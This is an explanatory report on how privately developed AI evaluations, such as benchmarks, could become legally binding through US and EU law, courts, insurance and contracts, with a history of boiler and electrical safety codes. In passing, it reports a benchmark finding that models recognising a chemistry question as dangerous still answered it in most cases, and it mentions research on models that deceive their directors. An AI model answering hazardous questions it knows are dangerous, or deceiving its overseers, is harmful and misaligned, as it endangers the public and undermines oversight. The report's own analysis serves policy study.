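# How privately developed AI evaluations could become legally binding standards

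## What is an AI evaluation, and what would make one legally binding?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new model improves on the last one. Buyers use the results to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could, for instance, help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Companies, nonprofits and research groups write most of these tests, and they don't need anyone's permission to do so.

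Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have started to refer in legislation to AI evaluations or to the people who run them. In other industries, engineering societies, insurers and trade bodies wrote tests for boilers, electrical goods, building materials and toys, and governments later made many of those tests a condition of selling or installing the product. Whether AI evaluations will also become legal requirements depends partly on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "AI standards".

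### Evaluations, standards and certificates

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models. DualChem, which the company Scale AI released in October 2026, is a fairly typical example. Scale developed it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's institute for AI testing, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose its 600 chemistry questions and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone develop a drug or poison people. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that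 models that identified the danger in a question still answered it in most cases. One set of questions can therefore measure both a model's ability, through its accuracy, and its behaviour, through its readiness to answer.

To run such a test, the evaluator sends each question to the model, stores the reply, grades it against the scoring rule and adds up the grades. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls an evaluation automated when software does the grading. That software is often another language model. The choice of grader is part of the test, since a stricter grader can lower every score.

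An evaluation suite is a collection of evaluations run together to support one judgement about a model. A developer worried about nerve agents might combine a question set like DualChem with a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.

A technical standard, by contrast, is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or test methods that its participants have agreed. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) starts from NIST's definition, an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", and stresses that domain experts do the agreeing. Most of the standards bodies that write and publish these documents are private, including ASTM and ASME in the United States, CEN in Europe and ISO internationally. *Role of Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications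 agency, explains that "shall" in a standard marks a requirement and "should" a guideline. It also says that an ISO standard usually takes about three years to go from first proposal to publication.

A benchmark doesn't have to go through the procedure for setting a standard, so its developers can publish it as soon as they finish it. Abdu and Jacobs point out that engineers in other fields use evaluations to check products against an agreed standard, whereas in AI the evaluations came first. They argue that AI companies claim the authority of standards for tests that never went through that procedure.

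Certification is a written statement, usually from a body independent of the seller, that a product or organisation meets a particular standard. The UL mark on an electrical appliance is a familiar example. A certificate depends on a standard that sets requirements, which is one reason a high benchmark score is not a certificate.

### Who writes AI evaluations now

AI developers write many evaluations themselves. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, from November 2026, introduced MedChemBench, a benchmark of how well models read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and pick the next compound to test. OpenAI also sells models that a drug company might choose based on such scores.

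Outside evaluators test models that other people build. METR, a nonprofit in California, studies how well models carry out long tasks without human help. It published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive the people directing them. Such groups need the developer's cooperation to examine anything a customer can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that developers typically granted this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence what the evaluators tested and published. The paper's co-authors include staff of both METR and Apollo.

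Other groups concentrate on benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, sets reasoning puzzles. Abdu and Jacobs quote its description of benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, wrote AILuminate, a benchmark of risk and reliability cited in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts Stanford University's HELM, which scores models on many measures at once, among the main evaluation efforts.

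Governments came to AI evaluation later. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists ten members of an international network that began in 2024, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. NIST has gone beyond giving advice. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data that only NIST supplies. Withholding the data stops developers from training their models on the answers. The programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

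NIST also writes guidance for other evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to running benchmarks released for comment in January 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November, also as a draft for comment. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now call AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. NIST offers the benchmark guide for voluntary adoption, so an evaluator may ignore it without breaking any law, even though a government agency wrote it. Privately written documents, meanwhile, can become binding.

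### Test method, pass mark and legal consequence

Calling a test "required" combines three separate decisions. Someone wrote the test method, the instructions that let others repeat the measurement. Someone chose the pass mark, the result that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Someone with public authority attached a legal consequence to passing or failing. These can be different people, and in older fields they often are.

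The American bar exam works this way. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a private nonprofit, writes the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, an entrance exam for the legal profession. It recommends a range for the pass mark, and each state or territory sets its own. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists marks from 610 in Iowa and Missouri to 620 in Illinois and Massachusetts. Oregon's Supreme Court ordered a mark of 615 for July 2026 and 620 afterwards. A score of 615 on the same exam is enough in Indiana, where the mark is 614, but one point short in Connecticut. NCBE also doesn't decide what happens to those who fail, because state authorities control who may practise law.

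In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 made headlines by receiving a passing score on the bar exam. The score changed nothing legally for the model, because no state attaches legal effect to a machine's result. Abdu and Jacobs cite the episode to argue that passing the bar exam is not the same as being able to do a lawyer's job. Their concern is validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to judge. Validity is independent of legal force, so a legislature can bind people to a test that measures the wrong thing.

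Scale published DualChem scores for about 30 models but did not specify a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that government has to make the policy decisions. NTIA found that standards bodies also hesitate to settle disputes about values and may be poorly equipped to do so. A standard can describe how to measure a risk without setting the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Leaving that point out makes the standard more durable, but a customer cannot then infer from compliance that anyone has managed the risk acceptably. NTIA concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements are needed to provide that assurance.

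Some AI developers make all the decisions themselves. Dave and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their release decisions to internal capability thresholds. A frontier AI framework is the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It can contain methods, thresholds and consequences, but the consequences are company policy, and the company can rewrite them unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

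Suppose hospitals want AI models to advise nurses on medicine doses. A nonprofit writes a "dose test" of 500 questions, each describing a patient and a prescription and asking for the right dose. The pass mark is 98%, or 490 correct answers. A government rule allows hospitals to buy only models that pass.

| Part | In the dose test | Who might set it |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | 500 questions, with instructions for putting them to a model and grading the replies | A nonprofit, a developer, a university, a standards body or a government institute |
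| Pass mark | 98% | The test's authors, a standards body, a medical association or the health ministry |
| Legal consequence | Hospitals may buy only models that pass | A legislature, or a regulator using powers that the legislature gave it |

Suppose a model answers 480 of the 500 questions correctly, or 96%. Every hospital in the country may buy it if the pass mark is 95%, but none may if the mark is 98%, even though the questions are the same. The scoring method involves similar choices that are harder to notice. If it counts all errors equally and the pass mark is 98%, a model that recommends ten fatal overdoses passes, while one that rounds eleven doses slightly too low fails. Whoever wrote that rule made a medical judgement, perhaps without the ministry noticing. Real standards may require the same kind of choice. NTIA cites a comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an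 advocacy group, that a standard for auditing bias may have to set how much a system's performance can differ by race or gender before it counts as biased.

The ministry could also keep the same questions and pass mark but attach a milder consequence to failing. It might only require sellers to publish their scores, or it might let hospitals buy a failing model if a pharmacist checks each dose. Either would still be a legal consequence. The nonprofit, however good its questions are, cannot forbid a hospital that never agreed to the test from buying a model that failed it. A private test binds the public at large only when a public authority attaches a legal consequence to the result.

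### Requirements in law and requirements in practice

Even without the government rule, the dose test might be hard to avoid. A malpractice insurer could refuse to cover hospitals that use untested models, or the largest hospital chains could decline to buy them. The test would then be a de facto requirement, meaning that sellers have to pass it to stay in business even though it isn't required by law.

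Brundage and colleagues, writing about audits of AI companies, describe several sources of this pressure. Buyers without much expertise can rely on a shared independent assessment instead of testing a model themselves. Some insurers already exclude harms that AI causes, and might offer cover if they had better evidence. Nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care in deploying advanced AI, so an organisation that followed a recognised assessment can cite it in court after an accident. Dave and colleagues also observe that investors' capital flows toward models with high benchmark scores, which makes a good score even more valuable.

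Failing a test may have the same practical effect on a seller whether an insurer or the law requires the test, but the remedies differ. A seller can look for another insurer, and an insurer can drop the test without consulting anybody. A legal requirement applies even if every buyer would do without it, and only a public authority can lift it, but the seller can usually challenge that authority in court. Contracts fall between the two. If a hospital writes the dose test into a purchase agreement, a court will normally enforce it, but only against the parties to the agreement.

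Government involvement does not by itself make testing legally required. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier (the most capable) AI models. The framework is voluntary, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the public still could not read it in September. A developer that values good relations with Washington may feel it has little choice but to take part, which is a form of de facto pressure from the government.

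### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation and a company audit look at different objects. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. (They use "evaluation" more loosely than most writers on benchmarks do, and let it cover organisations as well as models.)

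The 490 correct answers in the dose test give a hospital evidence about one version of one model on the day of the test. An auditor would want to know whether the company then sold that same version, and whether the questions were in the training data. They would also ask how staff handle a nurse's report of a wrong dose, and who in the company can halt a release. Asking the model another 5,000 questions would settle few of these points, because most of the answers are in records and in what people do.

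Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". A company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or have a model stolen, and a test of its public product might not reveal either problem. But audits vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how deep an audit goes. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out deception on any point that matters. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

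An audit also needs criteria, and how the law sets them affects which private parties hold power. A ministry that requires the dose test by name gives influence to the people who wrote its questions. It could instead require a yearly audit of every company that sells dose advice and let the auditors choose the tests, in which case the audit would be legally binding but no particular test would be.

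## By what legal routes does a private test become binding?

Public authorities, courts and buyers can give a private test legal force, but some of their methods bind a seller more strictly than others. The table compares these methods for a model that scores 96% on the dose test, two points below the pass mark.

| Route | Who acts | What a score of 96% means | Who has to prove what | How the test changes |
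|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference (US) | A federal agency, with the Federal Register's approval | Hospitals may not buy the model | The agency proves a violation | The agency makes a new rule, unless Congress has provided a shortcut |
| Presumption of conformity (EU) | The European Commission and a European standards body | The seller may still show in another way that the model meets the law | The seller proves compliance; after a pass, the authorities would have to disprove it | The Commission cites a new edition |
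| Negligence law | An injured patient, then a judge and jury | The patient can use the score as evidence of carelessness | The patient proves carelessness | Nobody has to adopt a new edition; the court asks what people knew at the time |
| Safe harbour | A legislature | The defendant loses a protection against lawsuits | The patient proves carelessness, which would be harder after a pass | The legislature amends the statute |
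| Recognition of the tester | An agency that licenses testers | The tester issues no certificate | The seller obtains a certificate before selling | The tester revises it, within the terms of its licence |
| Purchasing rules, insurance and contracts | A buyer or insurer | That buyer or insurer can turn the model away | Whoever alleges a breach of contract proves it | The parties agree on a new version |

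### Incorporation by reference

A US agency incorporates a document by reference when it names the document in a regulation instead of reprinting it. Agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and they can't enforce an unpublished rule against someone who didn't know about it. Under a 1966 provision, a document counts as published if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register approves the reference. The law then treats the document as if the agency had printed it in full, as the legal scholar Emily Bremer explains in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*. In *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, Bremer counted more than 17,000 incorporations of private standards in federal regulations as of January 2018.

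The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private "voluntary consensus" bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. To qualify under Circular A-119, an instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a body must have an open process, a balance of interests among the participants, due process and a right of appeal. All the agency staff Bremer interviewed said that without private standards bodies they would lack the time, resources and expertise to do their work.

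The dose test in its original form would not benefit from this preference, because one nonprofit wrote it without a ballot or an appeal. An agency could probably adopt it anyway. The Federal Register's regulations allow agencies to incorporate published criteria, specifications and similar material, and the Federal Aviation Administration regularly incorporates aircraft makers' service manuals, which no consensus body wrote.

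The agency would first propose a rule that named the test and take public comments. At least 20 working days before publishing the final rule, it would send a draft and a copy of the test to the Office of the Federal Register. That office checks, among other things, whether people can obtain the document and whether the rule identifies it properly. When Bremer wrote, a staff of three handled every request. The agency itself judges whether the 500 questions are any good. Once the rule took effect, a hospital that bought the 96% model would be breaking federal law. If the agency brought a case, it would have to prove the violation, but sellers would already have paid for testing.

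The wording of the private document can weaken the rule. If the dose test's instructions say that evaluators "should" ask each question three times, the agency may be unable to enforce that step, because "should" marks advice. A document can also rely on outside material. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, once proposed to incorporate a standard on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 others. An AI test that named a commercial language model as the grader could have a similar problem, because the model's owner could change or withdraw the model while the regulation stayed the same.

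### Fixed editions and the toy standard

A federal regulation that adopts a private standard has to name a particular edition. When the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one remains law until the agency makes another rule, which takes staff and time. When Bremer examined OSHA's regulations, they still referred to crane standards from the 1960s, and a construction company might have struggled to buy equipment that complied.

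Agencies can soften this in several ways. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it performs at least as well. OSHA can record a violation as too minor to matter. An agency can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a stated date unless somebody raises a serious objection. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) used one in May to replace the 2019 edition of a standard for toddler beds with the 2026 edition. The rule would take effect on 29 August unless a significant adverse comment arrived by 15 June. The method's weakness is that one such comment can stop the update.

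Congress went further for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made ASTM F963, a private toy-safety standard, mandatory from February 2009. Each revision becomes federal law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of it, as it must, unless the Commission tells ASTM within 90 days of the notice that the revision does not improve toy safety. Under the ordinary procedure, the old edition would stay in force unless officials acted.

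The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) records one such update. ASTM gave notice of the 2023 edition, the fifth revision since the Act's original version, on 23 October 2023. The Commission asked for comments, received two, and voted 4–0 to publish the change. The edition became mandatory on 20 April 2024. The regulation still names a single dated text. As it stood in February 2026, the Commission's *Requirements for toy safety* specified "ASTM F963-23" and the date ASTM approved it.

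In 2017, the Commission also used its power to refuse, rejecting a clause that in effect exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel limit. The clause had entered the standard without a ballot, and the Commission concluded that it made toys less safe. ASTM's 2023 edition set a 94-decibel limit for such toys when a child moves them. The older limit assumed that a toy was 25 cm from the child's ear, but Commission staff estimated that a toddler walking behind a push toy is about 63.5 cm from the noisy wheel. At that distance, a louder toy exposes the ear to a similar level of sound. The Commission could follow this reasoning and check the arithmetic, and it accepted the new limit.

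Where the private standard has a gap, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can write its own requirements. F963-23 had no specific performance requirements for neck floats, which hold a baby's head above water, so the Commission's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* (2025) added some in response to fatal hazards. The Commission's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025) set requirements for water beads, which swell when wet and can block a child's intestines.

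A statute like the toy law would help the dose test keep up with models that improve within months, but it would also put the agency under time pressure. If the nonprofit replaced all 500 questions and gave notice, officials would have 90 days to find out whether the new questions were worse. If the agency lacked clinical experts, the new edition might become law because nobody had finished checking it. Congress chose a more cautious rule for swimming pool drain covers. The Commission adopts a revision of that standard only if it determines that the change is in the public interest.

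### The objection to private lawmaking

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Courts let Congress pass some of that power to agencies, but they have been more suspicious of laws that give it to private groups. The public can't vote out the members of these groups, and the members may profit from the rules they write. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that allowed a majority of the coal industry to set hours and wages for the rest.

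Incorporating a fixed edition mostly avoids the problem, because the agency can read the text before deciding to adopt it. Bremer cites the legal scholar Jonathan Siegel, who argues that this is not a delegation at all. If a regulation instead required compliance with "the latest edition", a private body could change the law by revising its own document, and the public would lose its chance to comment. OSHA gave both reasons in 2011 for refusing to adopt the newest editions automatically. Bremer adds the practical point that an agency that approved of the first edition may have good grounds to dislike the second.

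The toy statute falls between adopting a fixed edition and updating fully automatically. Bremer regards it as acceptable because the Commission keeps the final say. One could object that an agency that stays silent for 90 days hasn't decided anything. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives Bremer's view some support. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates the figures behind a charge on telephone carriers, because the Federal Communications Commission retains the power to decide. A dose-test statute with a real agency veto would therefore be easier to defend legally than one that adopted whatever the nonprofit published next.

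### The European presumption of conformity

EU product laws often set safety requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one or more of the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, and they may decline. If a body accepts, its technical committees draft the standard. The Commission then assesses whether the text satisfies the request and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

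The citation gives the standard its legal effect. From then on, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still act against the product, but they have to show that it does not comply with the law. A seller may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance by other means. Article 40 of the EU AI Act adopts the same arrangement.

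Suppose EU law required dose-advice models to be "accurate enough for clinical use", and the Commission cited a CEN standard that contained the dose test and its 98% pass mark. A model that passed would be presumed to meet the accuracy requirement, but not requirements outside the standard, such as data security. The seller of the 96% model could try to prove its accuracy another way, such as with a trial in ten hospitals. That option would help a large company more than a small one that couldn't afford the trial.

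A new edition has no such effect until the Commission cites it, and the Commission often lets the old edition count for a transition period. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard it considers inadequate. The Commission may then withdraw or restrict the citation.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, which gave the Court power to interpret it. Cracks had appeared in a Dublin youth centre built with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the stone that can make it swell. A private body had written the harmonised standard for this kind of stone, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference.

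As in the American cases on delegation, the answer depended on how much control a public authority had kept. On the builder's dispute, the Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of the quality that Irish sales law required. A seller who meets a harmonised standard may therefore satisfy a regulator and still be liable to a customer.

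### Evidence in negligence cases

A private test can affect a lawsuit even if no legislature or agency has adopted it. A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and either side may cite a technical standard to show what reasonable care involves.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm forecast. Only some crews carried radios, so the owners could argue that they had followed the custom of their trade. Judge Learned Hand held them negligent anyway, writing that a calling "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". The court could consider custom, but it would decide what care the law required.

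*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies including cars, medical devices and digital platforms. Judges almost never treated compliance with a formal standard as conclusive, and they rarely treated non-compliance as enough by itself. Some courts exclude evidence of compliance from strict-liability claims, because those claims depend on whether a product was defective, not on how careful its maker was.

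A standard may not decide a case even when a court admits it as evidence. In a recent case against Tesla, the company wanted to argue that its system required a driver's constant supervision, citing an engineering standard that classifies driving automation. The judge allowed this over the plaintiffs' objection, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

A test carries more weight in court once a statute or regulation requires it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety rule may be found negligent for that reason alone, if the rule was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. If a federal regulation incorporated the dose test, a patient could argue that buying the 96% model was negligent in itself. A hospital that had bought a 99% model could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but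 it could still lose, because the law sets only a minimum and a reasonable hospital may need to do more.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards as evidence but not to let them define the duty of care. Their main reason is that industry custom persuades judges because it reflects the lessons of earlier accidents. Railway and car standards took decades to incorporate those lessons, whereas AI standards are arriving before most of the accidents. Judges also defer to doctors' customary practice partly because medicine is a licensed profession that can discipline its members, and AI engineers have no equivalent. Most AI evaluations also differ from the engineering standards that judges are used to trusting. They tend to appear in developers' own reports, and the models keep changing after release, so the parties to a case may disagree about which version of a test or model is relevant.

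AI tests would then reach a jury mainly through expert witnesses. The judge would ask whether an expert chose a suitable standard and applied it properly. In a case about an overdose, the patient's expert might run the dose test on the model and explain why its errors were dangerous. The hospital might reply that the model had passed. If the patient was three days old and none of the 500 questions concerned newborns, the pass would be weak evidence. The jury would consider what people knew and could have done at the time of the injury, although a court may also admit a later edition of the standard to show that a precaution was feasible.

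The prediction seems sound for the next few years, with some reservations. Hurwitz and Lu describe their set of cases as relatively small, and it includes only reported decisions. Settlements may also delay any clear rule about AI. According to reports in January 2026, the parties settled *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case about a chatbot companion, before an appeal court could set a precedent. Hurwitz and Lu also acknowledge a pressure in the other direction. A court might start to accept compliance with a well-known framework as good enough if the alternative is to ask a jury an almost unlimited question about how to build AI safely.

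### Statutory defences and safe harbours

A legislature can give compliance more weight by statute. Under a rebuttable presumption, compliance with a standard favours the defendant unless the injured person has enough evidence to overcome the presumption, while a full safe harbour blocks the claim. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies want standards partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but find that courts seldom provide this protection unless a statute specifically grants it.

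The strength of the protection varies from state to state. Utah has a presumption that a product is not defective if it complied with certain standards. In Texas, plaintiffs suing Toyota rebutted a similar presumption. Michigan went much further and protected manufacturers of federally approved drugs from almost all product-liability claims. Its supreme court upheld that law in 2003 against the objection that it delegated legislative power to a federal agency. The state repealed the protection in 2023.

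Congress can also block state claims through pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred certain state-law claims over a medical device that had passed a rigorous federal approval process, because the statute expressly ruled them out. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court refused to infer the same protection for a drug maker from federal regulation of drug labels.

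Some state AI laws already contain defences tied to recognised frameworks. A legislature could do the same with the dose test by presuming that a hospital took reasonable care if it used a model that passed. This might look less intrusive than a ban on untested models because nobody would have to take the test, but a pass mark set too low would make it harder for injured patients to prove negligence. If the nonprofit lowered the mark from 98% to 95% and the statute followed the latest edition of the test, more patients would face the presumption, although the nonprofit has no responsibility to them. A statute that named a fixed edition would prevent this, but it would also protect hospitals that relied on an outdated test.

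### Recognising the tester

Public authorities can also approve the organisations that carry out tests without specifying the test itself. An agency sets criteria for competence and independence, recognises the organisations that satisfy them, and accepts their certificates. OSHA does this with the laboratories that certify electrical equipment for workplaces. Some proposals for AI would have governments license independent verification organisations.

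The toy rules combine recognition with a mandatory test. ASTM F963 specifies what laboratories must measure, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission sets the criteria for accepting laboratories. An agency could regulate the dose test more loosely by recognising three testers, requiring every model to have a certificate from one of them, and letting each tester write its own questions. The testers could then replace questions that had leaked to developers without waiting for a new regulation.

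The seller would need a certificate before selling. A regulator who doubted the certificate would normally need to challenge it or withdraw the tester's recognition, depending on what the statute allowed. The binding requirement is harder to identify when testers can use different methods. A model that scored 96% with one tester might earn a certificate from another with easier questions, unless the agency compared their methods. A tester free to choose both the questions and the pass mark would also decide who may enter the market, which invites the same delegation objection as an automatically updated standard. The agency could better answer this objection if it set minimum criteria and could overturn a tester's decision.

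### Purchasing rules, insurance and contracts

A government can require a test for the products it buys without requiring it for all sales. Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards in both purchasing and regulation. For example, a public hospital system could put the dose test in its purchasing terms even if private hospitals remained free to buy any model. If the public system were large enough, sellers might prepare all their models for the test rather than maintain a separate version for one customer.

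A seller can also negotiate how a purchase contract allocates the burden of proof. If the seller promised that the model would score at least 98% throughout the contract, and a software update reduced the score to 96%, the hospital would have to prove the breach but not that anyone had been careless or that a patient had been harmed. An insurer that had made the test a condition of cover could likewise refuse a claim, subject to insurance law.

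Private parties can agree by contract to follow the latest edition of a test, but a federal agency generally can't require this in a regulation. The constitutional objection to delegation doesn't arise in a contract because the parties have consented. The risk is commercial, since a seller that signs a five-year contract on these terms commits to passing future editions without knowing what they will contain.

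Advertising can create a further obligation. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts use technical standards to interpret what a company has told its customers, as in litigation over Tesla's phrase "Full Self-Driving". A company that advertised its model as having "passed the dose test" could face a claim for misrepresentation if only an earlier version had passed, even if no law required the test.

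## How did private tests for boilers and electrical goods become law?

American insurers, engineers and manufacturers wrote safety rules for boilers and electrical equipment decades before the federal government regulated most workplaces. The boiler and electrical rules gained legal force in different ways. Massachusetts made its own boiler rules binding, and a private engineering society then wrote a code that could replace the separate state and city rules. For electrical goods, insurers backed a laboratory whose label local inspectors came to rely on, and a federal agency named the laboratory in a regulation more than 75 years after it opened.

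### Boiler explosions and the ASME code

A steam boiler bursts if the pressure inside exceeds what the metal can hold. In April 1865, three boilers exploded on the steamship *Sultana* on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that the country was busy with reconstruction after the Civil War and had little interest in a full investigation.

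Insurers had a stronger reason to care. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, lost money when boilers it insured exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported that Hartford had counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills accounted for 47 of the explosions.

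Boilers were also running at higher pressures. The typical rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and some users went higher to get more work out of the machine. More than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s. Since about 100,000 were in service by 1890, at least one boiler in 500 exploded in an average year.

Hartford, the main boiler insurer, issued construction standards in 1888. A year later, the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But factory owners could still buy boilers that did not meet the standards.

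On 10 March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed, burning coals and broken gas lines started fires among the trapped workers, and 58 people died. ASME's *Engineering History* says that the disaster led Massachusetts to set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. They limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, for example. (*The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME itself with assembling the board, which seems less likely for a body that wrote state law.)

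Each new state law created work for manufacturers who sold across state lines. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described a boiler that carried 22 stamps, one for each state standard it had to meet.

In 1911, the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), Edward Meier, proposed a single boiler code. Meier ran a boiler company, so he had a commercial reason to want one, although the society had discussed common technical standards since its first meeting. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists seven other members: two boiler manufacturers, two professors, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and a mechanical engineer. Brennan lists none of them as representing the people who worked beside boilers.

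Some manufacturers opposed the code's limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "propaganda for state control of boiler design". He also accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Parker was right that the code might become law, since states and cities soon began to adopt it.

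ASME published the code in the spring of 1915 as a 114-page book. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the society began certifying manufacturers the same year, and in 1916 it formed a committee made up solely of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. Both steps made the code easier for governments to use, and the committee let officials who enforced the code influence its next edition.

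In 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six colleagues founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers described it as the states' joint "enforcement body" for the ASME committee, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector in one state could then accept a boiler that a qualified inspector had examined in another. Manufacturers paid 25 cents to $3 to register each boiler, depending on its size. By 1924, 75 manufacturers were authorised to register boilers, and about 20,000 boilers carried the board's stamp. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of its code by law.

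### How much of the fall in deaths can the code explain?

Boiler explosions were once routine news but became rare during the twentieth century. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding" but gives no death rates from before and after the code was adopted. The early counts are also uncertain. For 1880, *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions, while Hartford counted 170. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) explains that the Board still had to redesign its reporting form in the 1990s to make the data more accurate and consistent.

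Boilers would probably have become safer without the code, though perhaps more slowly. Insurers had been inspecting them since the 1860s, and steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. Manufacturers later introduced better valves, X-ray examination of welds and reliable controls that shut off the fuel if the flame went out. The federal government began regulating steamboats long before the code. Explosions on them fell sharply after regulation began, but the risk per passenger-mile had already been declining.

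It is reasonable to give the code part of the credit, because it spread some of these improvements to manufacturers and owners who would otherwise have chosen cheaper boilers. A better estimate of its effect would come from comparing explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late, which can't be done with national totals.

### Insurers and the first electrical laboratory

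In 1892, fire insurers considered refusing to cover Chicago's upcoming world's fair. Its builders had run miles of electrical wiring close to walls of jute and plaster, and the insurers remembered the fire that had destroyed much of the city in 1871. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector for an association of fire insurers in Boston. The association had already rejected his proposal to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, says that the Chicago insurers issued their policies at least partly because of Merrill's inspections.

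Manufacturers at the fair began asking Merrill how to confirm that their products were safe. He founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire station with money from fire insurers and some of those manufacturers. The bureau ran its first test on 24 March 1894 and had equipment worth $350, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The insurers wanted to pay for fewer fires, and the manufacturers wanted evidence that would reassure insurers and customers.

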